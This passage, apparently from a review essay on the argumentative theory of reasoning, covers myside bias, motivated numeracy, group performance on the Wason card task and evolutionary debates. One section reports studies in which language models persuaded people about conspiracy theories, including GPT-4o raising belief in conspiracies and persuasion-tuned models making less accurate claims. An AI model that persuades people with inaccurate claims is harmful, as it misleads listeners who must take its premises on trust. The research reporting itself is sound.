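- The probability that it is sound is therefore 0.05 ÷ 0.30, or about 17%.

If the study had found deterrence, the same calculation would have given 0.45 ÷ 0.70, or about 64%. She makes no error in thinking much better of the study that agrees with her. The study that disagrees with her still lowers her confidence in deterrence from 90% to 75%.

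Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that even polarization is consistent with evaluating the evidence without bias. If they are right, neither the ratings nor the polarization proves that the students judged unfairly.

Uneven scrutiny is harder to excuse. People who check only the evidence they dislike will find its real flaws but miss equally real ones in the rest. Even if each criticism is fair, their overall verdict will lean towards what they already thought.

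The more recent, reassuring evidence also has a gap. *Confronting Core Issues* (2023) notes that researchers rarely see polarization when they test hot-button issues or viral misinformation, but know little about how people respond to information that targets their most deeply held attitudes.

### Does skill make bias worse?

Mercier says that in some cases the best reasoners are the most biased. The most famous evidence for this idea comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results and asked what it showed. In one version, the table described a trial of a skin cream:

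| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Patients did better without the cream (107 out of 128, or 84%) than with it (223 out of 298, or 75%), but the cream seems to work because 223 is the largest number in the table. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether crime had gone up or down in cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. By switching the column headings, the researchers could make the correct answer favour either side of the gun debate.

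People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun problem, highly numerate people whose side the data supported were 45 percentage points more likely to get the right answer than those whose side it contradicted. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled people used their skill selectively, doing the division only when they disliked the answer suggested by the tempting misreading.

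Later studies have not confirmed that numerical skill makes the bias worse. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) fixed their analysis in advance for *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* and did not find that numerate people were more biased. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) also found no such link in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*. It would be unwise to keep citing the 2017 result as evidence that clever people are especially prone to fooling themselves.

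The design also can't show why people misread the table. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand point out that people's politics correlate with what they already believe about the facts. Someone who has read for years that gun bans reduce crime has reason to double-check a table that seems to show otherwise, whether or not they want the ban to work.

### Bias or lack of effort

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand think that people mostly go wrong because they think too little. In *Lazy, not biased* (2019), they asked 3,446 people to judge whether political news headlines were accurate and to solve problems like the bat-and-ball problem. People who did better on the problems were better at telling real headlines from fake ones, even when the fake ones flattered their own party. If good reasoners mainly used their ability to defend their side, they should have been more inclined to believe those headlines.

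That result is only a correlation, but Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) followed it with an experiment, *Fake news, fast and slow*. Participants judged headlines in a hurry while remembering a pattern of dots, then judged them again with time to think. Thinking again reduced their belief in false headlines but not in true ones, whichever party the headlines favoured.

The headline readers corrected themselves with nobody to argue with, which seems to contradict the second experiment by Trouche and colleagues, where reconsidering did not help. But the headline readers had to decide whether to believe somebody else's claim, while the people with the logic problems had to defend an answer they had already given. Mercier and Sperber would call the first task evaluation and the second production, and they would expect people to do better at the first.

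Both camps call people lazy, but they disagree about when more thinking helps. Pennycook and Rand expect it to bring people closer to the truth. Mercier and Sperber expect this mainly when people are judging what others say. The studies of news headlines are a real problem for the view that solitary reflection is nearly always rationalization, but less of a problem for the narrower claim that people miss the flaws in an argument they have just made.

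Good reasoners also may not get their results by thinking longer. In *The smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) ran seven studies with the bat-and-ball problem. Participants gave a first answer under time pressure while another task occupied their memory, and could then take their time over a second. Many who ended with the correct answer, 5 cents, had already given it the first time and used the extra time only to confirm it.

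Mercier says earlier work by the same researchers contradicts the view that reasoning exists to reject mistaken intuitions. That work is also consistent with the unchanged score of 2.9 in the logic experiment. It complicates Pennycook and Rand's account, because people who do well on such problems may judge headlines better because they have sharper intuitions, and those who do badly may not be lazy.

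### Arguing with believers in conspiracy theories

People who believe conspiracy theories are among the hardest to persuade with counter-arguments. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 Americans who each described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they found convincing. Some then discussed the theory for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that the researchers had told to change participants' minds, while a comparison group chatted with the model about something unrelated.

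Most people did not give up their chosen theory, but belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading, so the shift was toward the evidence.

One advantage of a conversation is that the model could respond to the reasons each person had given. Someone writing an article to debunk theories about the September 11 attacks has to guess what readers find suspicious. The people who got the horse puzzle wrong also needed an explanation aimed at their own mistake.

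Researchers ran two follow-up studies in 2025 to find out what made the conversations persuasive. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert. The conversations worked about equally well, so people were not simply deferring to a machine they took to be neutral. In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the model's instructions. The effect persisted under most of the changes, but it largely depended on letting the model use facts and evidence. This fits Mercier and Sperber's theory, since people with strong opinions were responding to reasons.

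The reasons need not be true, however. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. The most persuasive models packed their messages with factual claims, but the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) then tested whether a language model could also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, 2,724 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for it or against it. The model was as good at raising belief as at lowering it, and participants gave better ratings to the version that promoted conspiracy theories. Truth did have some advantage,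 since the model became much worse at promoting the theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information, and a further conversation correcting the false claims reversed the increase in belief.

These participants may have judged well whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but sitting at a screen, they could not tell whether the evidence was real. Sarah would soon have found out if Martin had invented the breakdown on line A. A fluent speaker who can quickly invent plausible facts can mislead a listener who is good at judging reasons but has to take the premises on trust.

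### Where the line falls

The best-supported part of the asymmetry is that people judge their own arguments leniently. When they look for reasons to support an answer they already have, they accept weak ones and rarely notice that the answer is wrong. Listeners also seem to respond to strong arguments, including some listeners with firm opinions. But listeners are biased too. They pay less attention to people they distrust, favour any answer they believe is theirs, and look harder for flaws in conclusions they dislike.

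Whether people agree with an argument's conclusion may matter more than who wrote it. In 1983 Evans, Barston and Pollard found that people accepted most arguments whose conclusions they agreed with, and were poor at telling the valid ones from the invalid ones, even though somebody else had written them. Trouche and colleagues accept this, and suggest that people check an argument superficially whenever they agree with its conclusion. If they are right, we are bad at checking our own arguments mainly because we nearly always agree with them. A friend of Martin's who also wants him to live in Brooklyn would be hardly any better than Martin at finding the flaws in his argument.

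## Do groups that argue reach better answers than people working alone?

If people notice flaws in other people's arguments more easily than in their own, a group whose members disagree should catch mistakes that each of them would miss alone. Psychologists have mostly tested this prediction with a logic puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in 1966.

### The four cards

Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. Which cards do you need to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other?

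The right answer is A and 7, though many people choose A and 4. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too. The K doesn't matter either, since the rule is only about vowels.

Researchers often treat the choice of the 4 as confirmation bias, arguing that people look for cards that could support the rule. But people might just pick the two cards that the rule mentions. Whatever causes the mistake, the puzzle suits experiments on discussion because it takes no special knowledge. Somebody who has solved it can also explain in one sentence that a vowel behind the 7 would make the rule false.

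In *Collaborative reasoning* (1998), Moshman and Geil compared people who worked on the puzzle alone with small groups that discussed it. Only 9% of the individuals found the right cards, compared with 75% of the groups.

### How much comes from the best member

The more people a group has, the more likely it is that at least one of them can solve the puzzle alone. If 10% of people can, the chance that at least one of five randomly chosen people can is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. If that person always convinced the others, 41% of groups would succeed without finding anything that one member couldn't have found alone.

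Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins". Achieving it would already be impressive, because usually only one of the five members starts out with the right answer. If groups of five voted instead, they would succeed only when at least three members could solve the puzzle, which would happen less than 1% of the time. On a problem this hard, a group that votes does worse than a person working alone.

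Moshman and Geil's groups did far better than 41%, and some found the right cards although no member had chosen them alone. But the comparison depends heavily on how many people can solve the puzzle unaided. If 20% can, 67% of groups of five contain a solver, which is not far below the groups' 75% success rate.

Later experiments have mostly found smaller gains. *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021) is the largest collection of discussions, with 500 groups, nearly all of them paid workers meeting online. Each member answered alone, discussed the puzzle by text chat for a few minutes, then answered again, with a bonus for choosing the right cards. Among the online workers, 11% were right before the discussion and 32% after it. In 18 groups of volunteers from a university psychology department, the share who were right rose from 19% to 57%.

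Two other results fall in between. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, found that 9% of individuals and 50% of groups were right. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, report a Japanese experiment in which the figures were 20% and 63%. The table shows these results beside the chance that a group would contain at least one solver if its members were drawn at random from people like those who worked alone.

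| Experiment | Right alone | Right in groups | Groups of three with a solver | Groups of five with a solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshman and Geil | 9% | 75% | 25% | 38% |
| Maciejovsky and Budescu | 9% | 50% | 25% | 38% |
| Japan | 20% | 63% | 49% | 67% |
| Karadzhov and colleagues, volunteers | 19% | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Karadzhov and colleagues, online | 11% | 32% | 30% | 44% |

Only the first two experiments clearly show groups doing better than their best members would have done alone. If the Japanese groups had four or five members, their result could come entirely from members who had already solved the problem convincing the rest. The online groups had about three members each, so their 32% success rate is close to what we would expect if solvers always convinced the others and no one found the answer during discussion.

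In 44% of the online and volunteer groups where somebody finished with the right answer, however, nobody had started with it. Discussion therefore did produce new solutions, but the total was still only about 32% because some people who had the right answer failed to convince their groups.

How much the online groups gained also depends on the scoring. Karadzhov and colleagues say that 64% of groups improved, but they gave partial credit for each card a person handled correctly. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used 100 of the groups as a benchmark for simulated discussions and counted only the exact pair of cards as right. On that scoring, 41% of the human groups improved and 4% got worse. Agreement was no reason to think a group was right, since of the 24 groups whose members all finished with the same answer,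 11 were right and 13 were wrong. About a fifth of participants never typed a word, and Shao counted them as keeping the last cards they had selected, which makes full agreement rarer.

Pairs seem to gain least. In *A formal and experimental study of an abstract version of Wason's task* (2011), psychology students working in pairs did reliably better than students working alone, but only four of the 32 pairs succeeded.

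### Arguments or confidence?

A person with the right answer might win the others over just by sounding sure of it. Confidence does have some influence. In 1997, Zarnoth and Sniezek gave pairs of people easy mathematical problems. The pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer in all 24 cases where it was right and in seven of the 12 where it was wrong.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tried to separate the influence of arguments from that of confidence. They first had 42 students in Paris solve the bat-and-ball problem and two others like it. After each problem, the students read an earlier participant's explanation, printed to remove tone of voice and free of phrases such as "it's obvious". Students switched to the right answer in 18 of the 40 cases where they had been wrong and read an argument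 for it, and none switched in the 35 cases where they had been right and read an argument for the wrong answer.

The researchers then used a harder puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, but most people say we can't tell because we don't know whether Linda is married. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her.

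Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 39% changed their minds after reading one argument for the right one, and nearly all of those could then explain it. People who had been very sure of the wrong answer were no harder to persuade than people who had been less sure. The argument's wording was not persuasive by itself. When the researchers altered the question so that the same argument no longer worked, only one of 26 people was persuaded by it.

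Swiss students tried the Linda puzzle alone, then discussed it in groups of three to five. Eleven of the 22 groups in the analysis included somebody who had solved it, and all 11 adopted that person's answer. In five of them, one student convinced peers who had all agreed on the same wrong answer, and in four, the most confident member had been wrong. Three more groups worked out the answer although no member had found it alone. The researchers excluded one group that contained a solver but chose another answer, because its members pointed out that a widower may count as neither married nor unmarried. These results are better evidence than a comparison with an estimated baseline, because the researchers knew which groups contained a solver.

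Some of the students had also learned how to solve this type of puzzle. When they worked alone again, 39% solved two new ones, compared with 22% who had solved the first puzzle alone. Students who had only deferred to a confident classmate could not have solved the new puzzles.

The pattern was less consistent among children aged about ten. On two arithmetic problems, 14 of the 15 groups in which some child had found the right answer settled on it. On a third, a version of the horse-trading puzzle with stamps, only eight of 13 did, and the most confident child often prevailed even when wrong. Trouche and colleagues suggest that a child who has done the sum correctly may find it hard to contradict a confident classmate who defends the tempting wrong answer.

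A correct but counter-intuitive answer seems to spread through argument more than through copying. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier compared large groups whose members could discuss a problem with groups whose members could only show each other their answers. The correct answer spread when people could discuss the problem, but spread little or not at all when they could only see each other's answers.

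People can also learn from each other without arguing. Maciejovsky and Budescu replaced discussion of the card puzzle with auctions in which participants competed for money, and found that people learned as much as they did in ordinary groups. They attribute this to the pooled information and to feedback on earnings. People who only see each other's answers get no such feedback, so the auction result is compatible with the result for them. But given the auction result, we can't credit argument with every gain that groups make.

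### Japan, Guatemala and the experts

Most experiments on group reasoning have used students in Western countries, where schools teach debate and people tolerate open disagreement. Psychologists often describe Japanese culture as less welcoming to argument. The rise from 20% to 63% on the card puzzle among Japanese participants therefore matters, even if it could be explained entirely by solvers convincing the others.

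The same researchers also asked Japanese participants to estimate the weights of animals, first alone and then with a partner. Discussion made people more accurate, but only in the final estimates they gave in private. The researchers think participants went along with their partners to keep the peace, even when they knew it wouldn't improve the answer. If so, discussion had improved people's judgement, but the answers the pairs agreed on didn't show it.

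In *Evidence for benefits of argumentation in a Mayan indigenous population*, Castelain, Girotto and colleagues report two studies with indigenous Maya in Guatemala, whose reasoning also improved with discussion. When reasoning alone, participants showed myside bias and failed to correct themselves, but arguments for the right answer convinced them more often than arguments for a wrong one. These results make it unlikely that the group benefit comes from Western schooling, though studies of a few populations can't show that it is universal or equally large everywhere.

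In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked Americans, Indians, Japanese, European managers and psychologists of reasoning to guess how well individuals and groups do on the card puzzle. Every sample underestimated how much better groups do, even after participants had heard the solution or had just solved the puzzle in a group. The size of the underestimate depends on which result the guesses are compared with, since a low guess for groups is much further from Moshman and Geil's 75% than from the online workers' 32%.

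### Estimating numbers

Estimating a quantity is a different problem, because a group can combine its members' guesses without discussion by averaging them. Suppose three people guess that an ox weighs 400, 500 and 750 kg. Their average is 550 kg, and if that is the true weight, the average is more accurate than any of the guesses. This is called the wisdom of the crowd, and averaging works when some people guess too high and others too low, so that their errors cancel out.

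Talking can make a group's average guess less accurate. If the person who guessed 400 kg speaks first and the others lower their guesses to 450 and 550 kg, the average falls to 467 kg. Lorenz and colleagues found in 2011 that social influence can damage the wisdom of crowds by making people's estimates more alike without making them more accurate.

According to Karadzhov and colleagues, however, Navajas and colleagues (2018) showed that small discussion groups can outperform the wisdom of the crowd. The two findings need not conflict. Somebody who hears only "400" can only move towards it or ignore it, while somebody who hears "I used to farm, and a big bull was about 900" can work out a new estimate. Discussion should therefore improve numerical estimates when people exchange information or methods, and worsen them when people exchange only the numbers.

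### When everybody agrees

People who already share an opinion tend to hold it more strongly after discussing it together. Psychologists call this group polarization. In a 1969 experiment, Moscovici and Zavalloni had French students discuss President de Gaulle, whom they mostly liked, and Americans, whom they mostly didn't. Afterwards the students thought better of de Gaulle and worse of Americans. Mercier expects this when nobody disagrees, because people keep giving reasons for the shared opinion without examining them.

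However, a group is sometimes right to become more extreme after discussion. Suppose three friends think a new restaurant is equally likely to be good or bad. Each then hears a favourable report from a different person, and such a report is twice as likely if the restaurant is good as if it is bad. Each friend should now be 67% sure that it is good. When they share these reports, they each have three independent ones, which together are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as likely if the restaurant is good, so they should all become 89% sure.

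If all three had read the same review, they would have only one report between them and should stay at 67%. People who know the same people and read the same newspapers can easily count one piece of evidence several times. Myside bias adds to the problem, because a friend who had also heard a complaint about the food might see no point in mentioning it. A shift towards the extreme is therefore a bad sign only when the members' reasons overlap or when members withhold reasons that count against the group's view.

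Shared beliefs can also make a group worse at logic. Massolo and colleagues gave 239 Argentinian students eight short arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. About half of the students worked alone and the rest in groups of three to five. In one argument, the premises were that no writer is an actress and that some famous women are actresses, and the conclusion was that some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises could still hold if every writer were a famous woman.

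Groups did slightly better overall, averaging 6.1 right answers out of eight against 5.7 for individuals. But on the two invalid arguments with believable conclusions they did worse, averaging 1.0 right against 1.2. The researchers suggest that when everyone in a group believes a conclusion, they all look for a way to make the argument work, and several people are more likely than one to find it. Groups did about as well as individuals on invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, so they weren't just more willing to call any argument valid. Their worse score on the believable ones is uncertain, though, because the analysis counts each member separately even though each group gave only one answer. A second study with 115 students found a difference in the same direction, but it wasn't reliable.

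### When nobody can prove the answer

Patrick Laughlin, who studied group problem-solving for decades, ranked problems by how clearly people can demonstrate the right answer. Problems in mathematics and logic are at one end of the scale, and matters of judgement or taste are at the other. The less demonstrable the answer, the more supporters it needs before a group will adopt it. One person with a proof may be enough to convince a group about an equation, but on a matter of taste the group usually follows a two-thirds majority.

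Massolo and Traversi, in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, tested whether a controversial subject makes groups more likely to adopt the majority's answer to a logic problem. They compared the 115 students, who judged factual arguments, with 111 others who judged arguments of the same logical forms about abortion. Groups scored higher than individuals on both the factual arguments (78% to 71%) and the abortion ones (77% to 67%). Massolo and Traversi conclude that the correct answer prevailed in groups discussing the factual arguments, while the majority's answer prevailed in those discussing abortion.

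Their figures don't support the contrast well. On the factual arguments, a member who alone had the right answer persuaded the group only 27% of the time. On the abortion arguments, such a member succeeded in seven of 17 cases (41%). Individuals got 71% of the factual arguments right, so almost every group of five would have contained someone with the right answer. If one such member had been enough to persuade the rest, the groups would have scored close to 100%. Judging from how often individuals got each type of argument right, groups could have scored about 80% just by voting. In the abortion study, 92% of the students were on the same side of the issue, so it provides little evidence about how opponents argue.

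These experiments show that having a demonstrable answer isn't enough if nobody in the group can demonstrate it. Students without training in logic may sense that an argument is invalid but be unable to explain why, and just saying "it doesn't follow" gives the others little to evaluate. In the four-card problem, anyone can point to the 7 to show how the rule could be broken.

When a question has no agreed answer, such as which apartment Sarah and Martin should choose, researchers can't score the result. They can see that majorities have more influence on such questions, but they can't tell whether the decisions are worse. Discussion can still correct false beliefs that affect the choice, such as how long a commute takes.

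### What a group needs

Laughlin and Alan Ellis wrote in 1986 that the person with the right answer must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it, and that the others must be able to follow. Levin and Druyan found in 1993 that discussion made children worse at a problem about speed. Trouche and colleagues point out that solving it required knowing the difference between ordinary and angular speed, which the 13-year-olds had presumably never encountered. The children with the wrong answer probably had the more sensible arguments.

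A good argument can overcome other people's confidence only if the person with the right answer speaks. Aramovich and Larson found in 2013 that people who were alone in having the right answer, and weren't very confident of it, tended to keep it to themselves. A group that lets its most confident members talk first may therefore never hear the argument it needs. The fifth of the online participants who stayed silent may have included some such people.

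Mercier sets two conditions, shared incentives and disagreement, and disagreement seems more important. Without it, nobody examines the arguments closely, as with the one about writers and famous women. The auctions suggest that people can learn from each other even while competing, at least when the results show who was right. Ordinary conversations have no such results, and people who would gain by misleading each other have less reason to listen.

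After his experiment with Geil, Moshman reviewed research on group reasoning and concluded that groups are sometimes more rational than any of their members and sometimes less so, depending partly on their size and circumstances. Someone who wants help with a decision is therefore likely to get more from one person who disagrees, knows something about the subject and is willing to explain the disagreement than from three friends who already agree and will mostly offer encouragement. This applies only if an explanation can help settle the question.

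## Does this evidence show what reasoning evolved for?

These experiments show how people reason today. Mercier and Sperber's theory is about why natural selection produced and kept the ability to reason, which nobody can observe. Even if people are lenient with their own arguments and demanding with other people's, reasoning might have evolved for another purpose and happen to work this way. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that reasoning suits argument, but weaker evidence that it evolved for argument.

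### From fit to function

Mercier and Sperber try to bridge this gap by looking for "signature effects", which are strengths and weaknesses that a trait should have if it evolved for one job but that would be odd if it had evolved for another. Their model case is the flat sole of the human foot, and their main example in reasoning is myside bias. They accept that the theory would be false if the main features of reasoning turned out to match some other function.

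How strongly myside bias supports the argumentative theory depends on how likely the bias would be if the theory were wrong. Suppose somebody thinks it equally likely that reasoning evolved for argument and that it evolved to correct private mistakes. She thinks reasoning had a 90% chance of being biased on the first theory and a 30% chance on the second. Learning that it is biased should raise her confidence in the first theory to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If she then learns that a private thinker with an ordinary memory would very likely be biased too, and raises the 30% to 80%, her confidence falls to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. The bias then gives her little reason to favour either theory.

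Evidence from the success of groups has the same weakness. Drew Khlentzos and Bruce Stevenson, who commented on the 2011 article, point out that people in a group have more information because they hear each other's ideas and reasons. Someone who hears four other people's thoughts about the cards should do better, whatever reasoning evolved for. Mercier and Sperber reply that the same people fail alone even though they want the right answer just as much. Their reply addresses motivation, but not the extra information people get in a group. The experiments that presented people's own arguments to them as a stranger's are better evidence, because the argument stayed the same.

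John Opfer and Vladimir Sloutsky object to the comparison with feet. They say that to show the foot's structure is for walking, one has to show that a different structure would help or hinder walking, not just that walking strengthens the foot. Likewise, if people reason better when they argue, then arguing helps reasoning, but the theory depends on reasoning helping people argue. Opfer and Sloutsky doubt that it does, because emotional appeals take less effort and can persuade people just as well.

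Mercier and Sperber answer that such appeals benefit speakers only while listeners give in to them, and that listeners who need accurate information do better to weigh the reasons. They cite an experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo in which students heard arguments for introducing a comprehensive final-year exam. Students who would have had to take the exam were influenced much more by strong arguments than by weak ones. One strong argument was data showing that graduate schools preferred applicants who had passed such an exam. The Linda puzzle also partly answers the objection, since the argument persuaded almost nobody once it was no longer a good one.

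### A tool that changed jobs

A trait that evolved for one use can later take on another, which biologists call exaptation. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have begun in argument, but holds that people then came to use it for private reflection and decisions about the future. He contrasts an old mind, broadly shared with other animals, that repeats what has worked before with a new mind that can imagine what has never happened. One of his examples is that politicians have refrained from using nuclear weapons since 1945, presumably because they could foresee the consequences.

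Mercier and Sperber don't rule this out. They point out that people also use their mouths to play wind instruments and their noses to judge wine. Such a use becomes a function only if it helps people enough to survive and reproduce. They still think the failings of reasoning make most sense if its main function is argument.

This disagreement is smaller than it looks. If our ancestors kept the ability to reason partly because it helped them plan, then planning is one of its functions by Mercier and Sperber's own definition, and the only question is which function is the main one. The philosopher Keith Frankish argues that this is hard to settle because sound arguments tend to be convincing and good decisions tend to be easy to defend, so a mind built for arguing would often reach the same conclusions as one built for thinking.

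Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran, in *Reasoning as deliberative in function but dialogic in structure and origin*, take another possibility from the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky. On this view, reasoning is a conversation that people have learned to hold in their own heads, and its purpose there is to help them reach new conclusions. Mercier and Sperber ask why a tool for private thought should take the form of a conversation. Computer scientists have written many reasoning programs, typically without two sides that answer each other. Mercier and Sperber therefore regard the inner dialogue as a sign that reasoning evolved for real ones. But the dialogue form could show where the ability came from without showing why people kept it.

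Practice in arguing can improve the work people do alone. Deanna Kuhn and her colleagues had middle-school students debate serious issues with each other in writing over several months. The students then wrote better essays on a new topic than a matched group at the same school, and more often considered the strengths and weaknesses of both sides. Mercier and Sperber object that most studies of this kind measure knowledge about arguments, which people don't need in order to argue, just as they can speak fluently without knowing what a verb is. The essays fit Vygotsky's view, but they show what people can learn in a few months, and natural selection may have had no part in that learning.

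If solitary reasoning was useful too, we might expect natural selection to have made it better. Dogramaci compares its flaws to a limit of the human eye, which detects only a narrow band of the sun's light. The eye has this limit partly because eyes first evolved in water, where other wavelengths fade much faster. Mercier and Sperber similarly explain poor solitary reasoning by saying that modern life has taken reasoning out of its original social setting. But nobody has shown that early humans lacked occasions for thinking alone, and Dogramaci suspects that unbiased solitary reasoning would often have helped them a lot.

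Mercier and Sperber could answer that better private reasoning would have added little, since they hold that intuition guides the vast majority of our actions. This is plausible for routine choices, but it doesn't explain why selection didn't help people in the cases where their intuitions misled them.

### What does the speaker gain?

Dogramaci's main objection is that myside bias helps speakers spread what they already believe, and it isn't obvious why that would benefit them. This differs from being able to make listeners believe whatever suits the speaker, which is clearly useful. A forager who convinces a neighbour of her views on where to find food may gain a helper, or the neighbour may get to the food first.

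Dogramaci divides the cases by who has the better evidence. Suppose two people disagree about tomorrow's weather after looking at the same clouds. Either could have misread the sky, so neither gains on average by persuading the other. Now suppose one of them has also heard a forecast. If she knows that this gives her better evidence, she can mention the forecast and needs no bias. If she doesn't know, a habit of pushing her own view will make her push it just as hard on days when her evidence is worse.

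In reply to a draft of the paper, Mercier said that both sides do best to start by assuming they are right, and then let listeners sort true beliefs from false ones. Dogramaci doubts this, because people who readily give ground when others disagree might find the truth just as efficiently.

Mercier and Sperber also argue that myside bias lets people divide the work of finding arguments. In an example that Dogramaci discusses, two engineers have to choose between a suspension bridge and a cantilever. If each looks for arguments for a different design, each has to find only half as many as if both studied both designs. They can then judge each other's case. Dogramaci thinks this argument may have some merit for bridges, but the reasons that bear on most everyday choices aren't hard to find. When people do miss them, the cause is usually myside bias itself.

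*Can confirmation bias improve group learning* offers some support for the idea that bias can be useful. In its models, groups with moderate confirmation bias did better than groups with none. Stubborn members made the group test its options more thoroughly, so it was less likely to settle too early on a poor one. However, the bias in these models affects how people treat evidence they receive, where Mercier and Sperber expect them to be fair. The models also show a benefit to the group, while Mercier and Sperber hold that reasoning serves individuals' interests.

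Dogramaci's weather example leaves out a common kind of disagreement. Martin's belief that Brooklyn is better partly reflects his own interests, so he does gain if Sarah comes to share it. Mercier and Sperber say that most arguments are about local matters like this, such as whether to walk or take the bus. They also say that people argue for whatever they would benefit from others believing. If that is right, the bias should favour the side a person is arguing for, even when they don't believe it.

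Christopher Wolfe and Anne Britt found this pattern when they assigned people to write essays for or against an unpopular proposal. The essays were one-sided just as often when the writers disagreed with the position they had to defend. This helps answer Dogramaci, because a bias toward whichever side people need to defend is useful for influencing others. But it doesn't help with disagreements like the one about the clouds, where both people just want to be right. If most arguments among early humans were like that, myside bias would be poor evidence for the theory.

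### Other explanations of the bias

Wolfe himself takes his results as evidence against Mercier and Sperber. In his experiments, readers agreed more with essays that raised and rebutted the other side's points than with essays that left them out. If selection shaped the bias toward one's own side for persuasion, the bias serves that purpose poorly. Mercier and Sperber reply that writing essays is no more a basic skill of argument than writing novels is a basic skill of language. In conversation, people can wait for an objection before answering it. They add that Wolfe and Britt supplied the arguments, so the writers didn't have to think of reasons against their own opinions. These replies are fair, but they also make the essays weaker evidence for the theory.

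The bias could also be a side effect of how memory works. Elke Weber and Eric Johnson propose that people choosing between two options search their memory for reasons in favour of one and then the other. The first search temporarily makes reasons for the second option harder to recall, so whichever option they consider first ends up with more support. This would happen even to someone with nobody to argue with. Mercier and Sperber answer that Weber and Johnson explain how the bias comes about, while the argumentative theory explains why people have a process that works this way. Both could be true. But if memory works like this for reasons that have nothing to do with argument, the bias needs no further explanation.

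Low effort is easier to test, since paying people should make them try harder. In the studies that Mercier and Sperber review, payment mostly didn't improve performance on reasoning problems, including the four-card problem. They conclude that people who are paid may reason more but are just as biased. This is evidence that laziness isn't the whole explanation. We can learn little about memory from these studies, because paying people doesn't increase how much they can remember.

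Prior beliefs also explain some apparent bias, as in the death penalty studies. In Cognition and Culture's *Blatant bias and blood libel*, Mercier welcomes analyses that find a sensible use of prior beliefs where psychologists had seen bias. These analyses are compatible with his theory because they concern how people judge information they receive. Being 90% sure of something is no reason to overlook the objections when listing arguments for and against it.

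Michel and Peters (2020), in *Confirmation bias without rhyme or reason*, raise a more serious problem. They argue that confirmation bias also exists outside reasoning, including in perception and in people's confidence in their judgements. For example, someone who decides that a cloud of dots on a screen is drifting left may then give too little weight to the dots drifting right, even though they aren't giving anybody reasons. On their reading, a central prediction of the theory is that the bias is specific to reasoning, so they think such cases undermine the theory's main evidence.

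Mercier and Sperber can partly defend their theory, because they already distinguish a biased search for reasons from merely relying on a belief. They could say that the bias in perception only resembles the one in reasoning. But if people favour their first answer even when judging dots, we should be less surprised to find the same tendency in reasoning, whatever reasoning evolved for. The 30% in the calculation above would then have to go up.

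### Sorting results afterwards

The argumentative theory predicts that people are biased when they produce arguments and fair when they evaluate them. It can therefore accommodate almost any result if researchers decide afterwards which of the two they were studying. Mercier and Sperber's treatment of belief bias illustrates this problem. In experiments on belief bias, people read someone else's arguments and tend to accept invalid ones with believable conclusions. This looks like evaluation, yet in 2011 Mercier and Sperber offered it as evidence of confirmation bias. Mercier has since defended belief bias as a reasonable use of prior beliefs.

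The complaint does not apply when researchers fix the labels beforehand, as they did in the swapped-argument experiments. If people had accepted an argument equally readily as their own and as a stranger's, that would have counted against the theory. Mercier and Sperber also write that finding a culture whose members were unable to reason or unwilling to argue would be "a deadly blow", and they know of none. The theory is hardest to test on people who change their minds alone, such as those who reconsidered news headlines, because judging what somebody else wrote counts as evaluation even when nobody else is there.

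### Correcting mistakes and making plans

The traditional alternative is that reasoning evolved to correct a person's own mistakes. Robert Sternberg imagines two people who argue equally well about whether a threat is real. The one who fails to see the threat dies, so selection should favor being right over being persuasive. Mercier and Sperber reply that their theory already gives truth a role, because listeners evaluate arguments to be well informed.

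If reasoning evolved to correct mistakes, someone thinking alone about an answer that already seems right should look for signs that it is wrong. If reasoning evolved for argument, they should mostly look for support. People who had to justify their quick answers to the logic problems didn't improve, which favours the argumentative theory.

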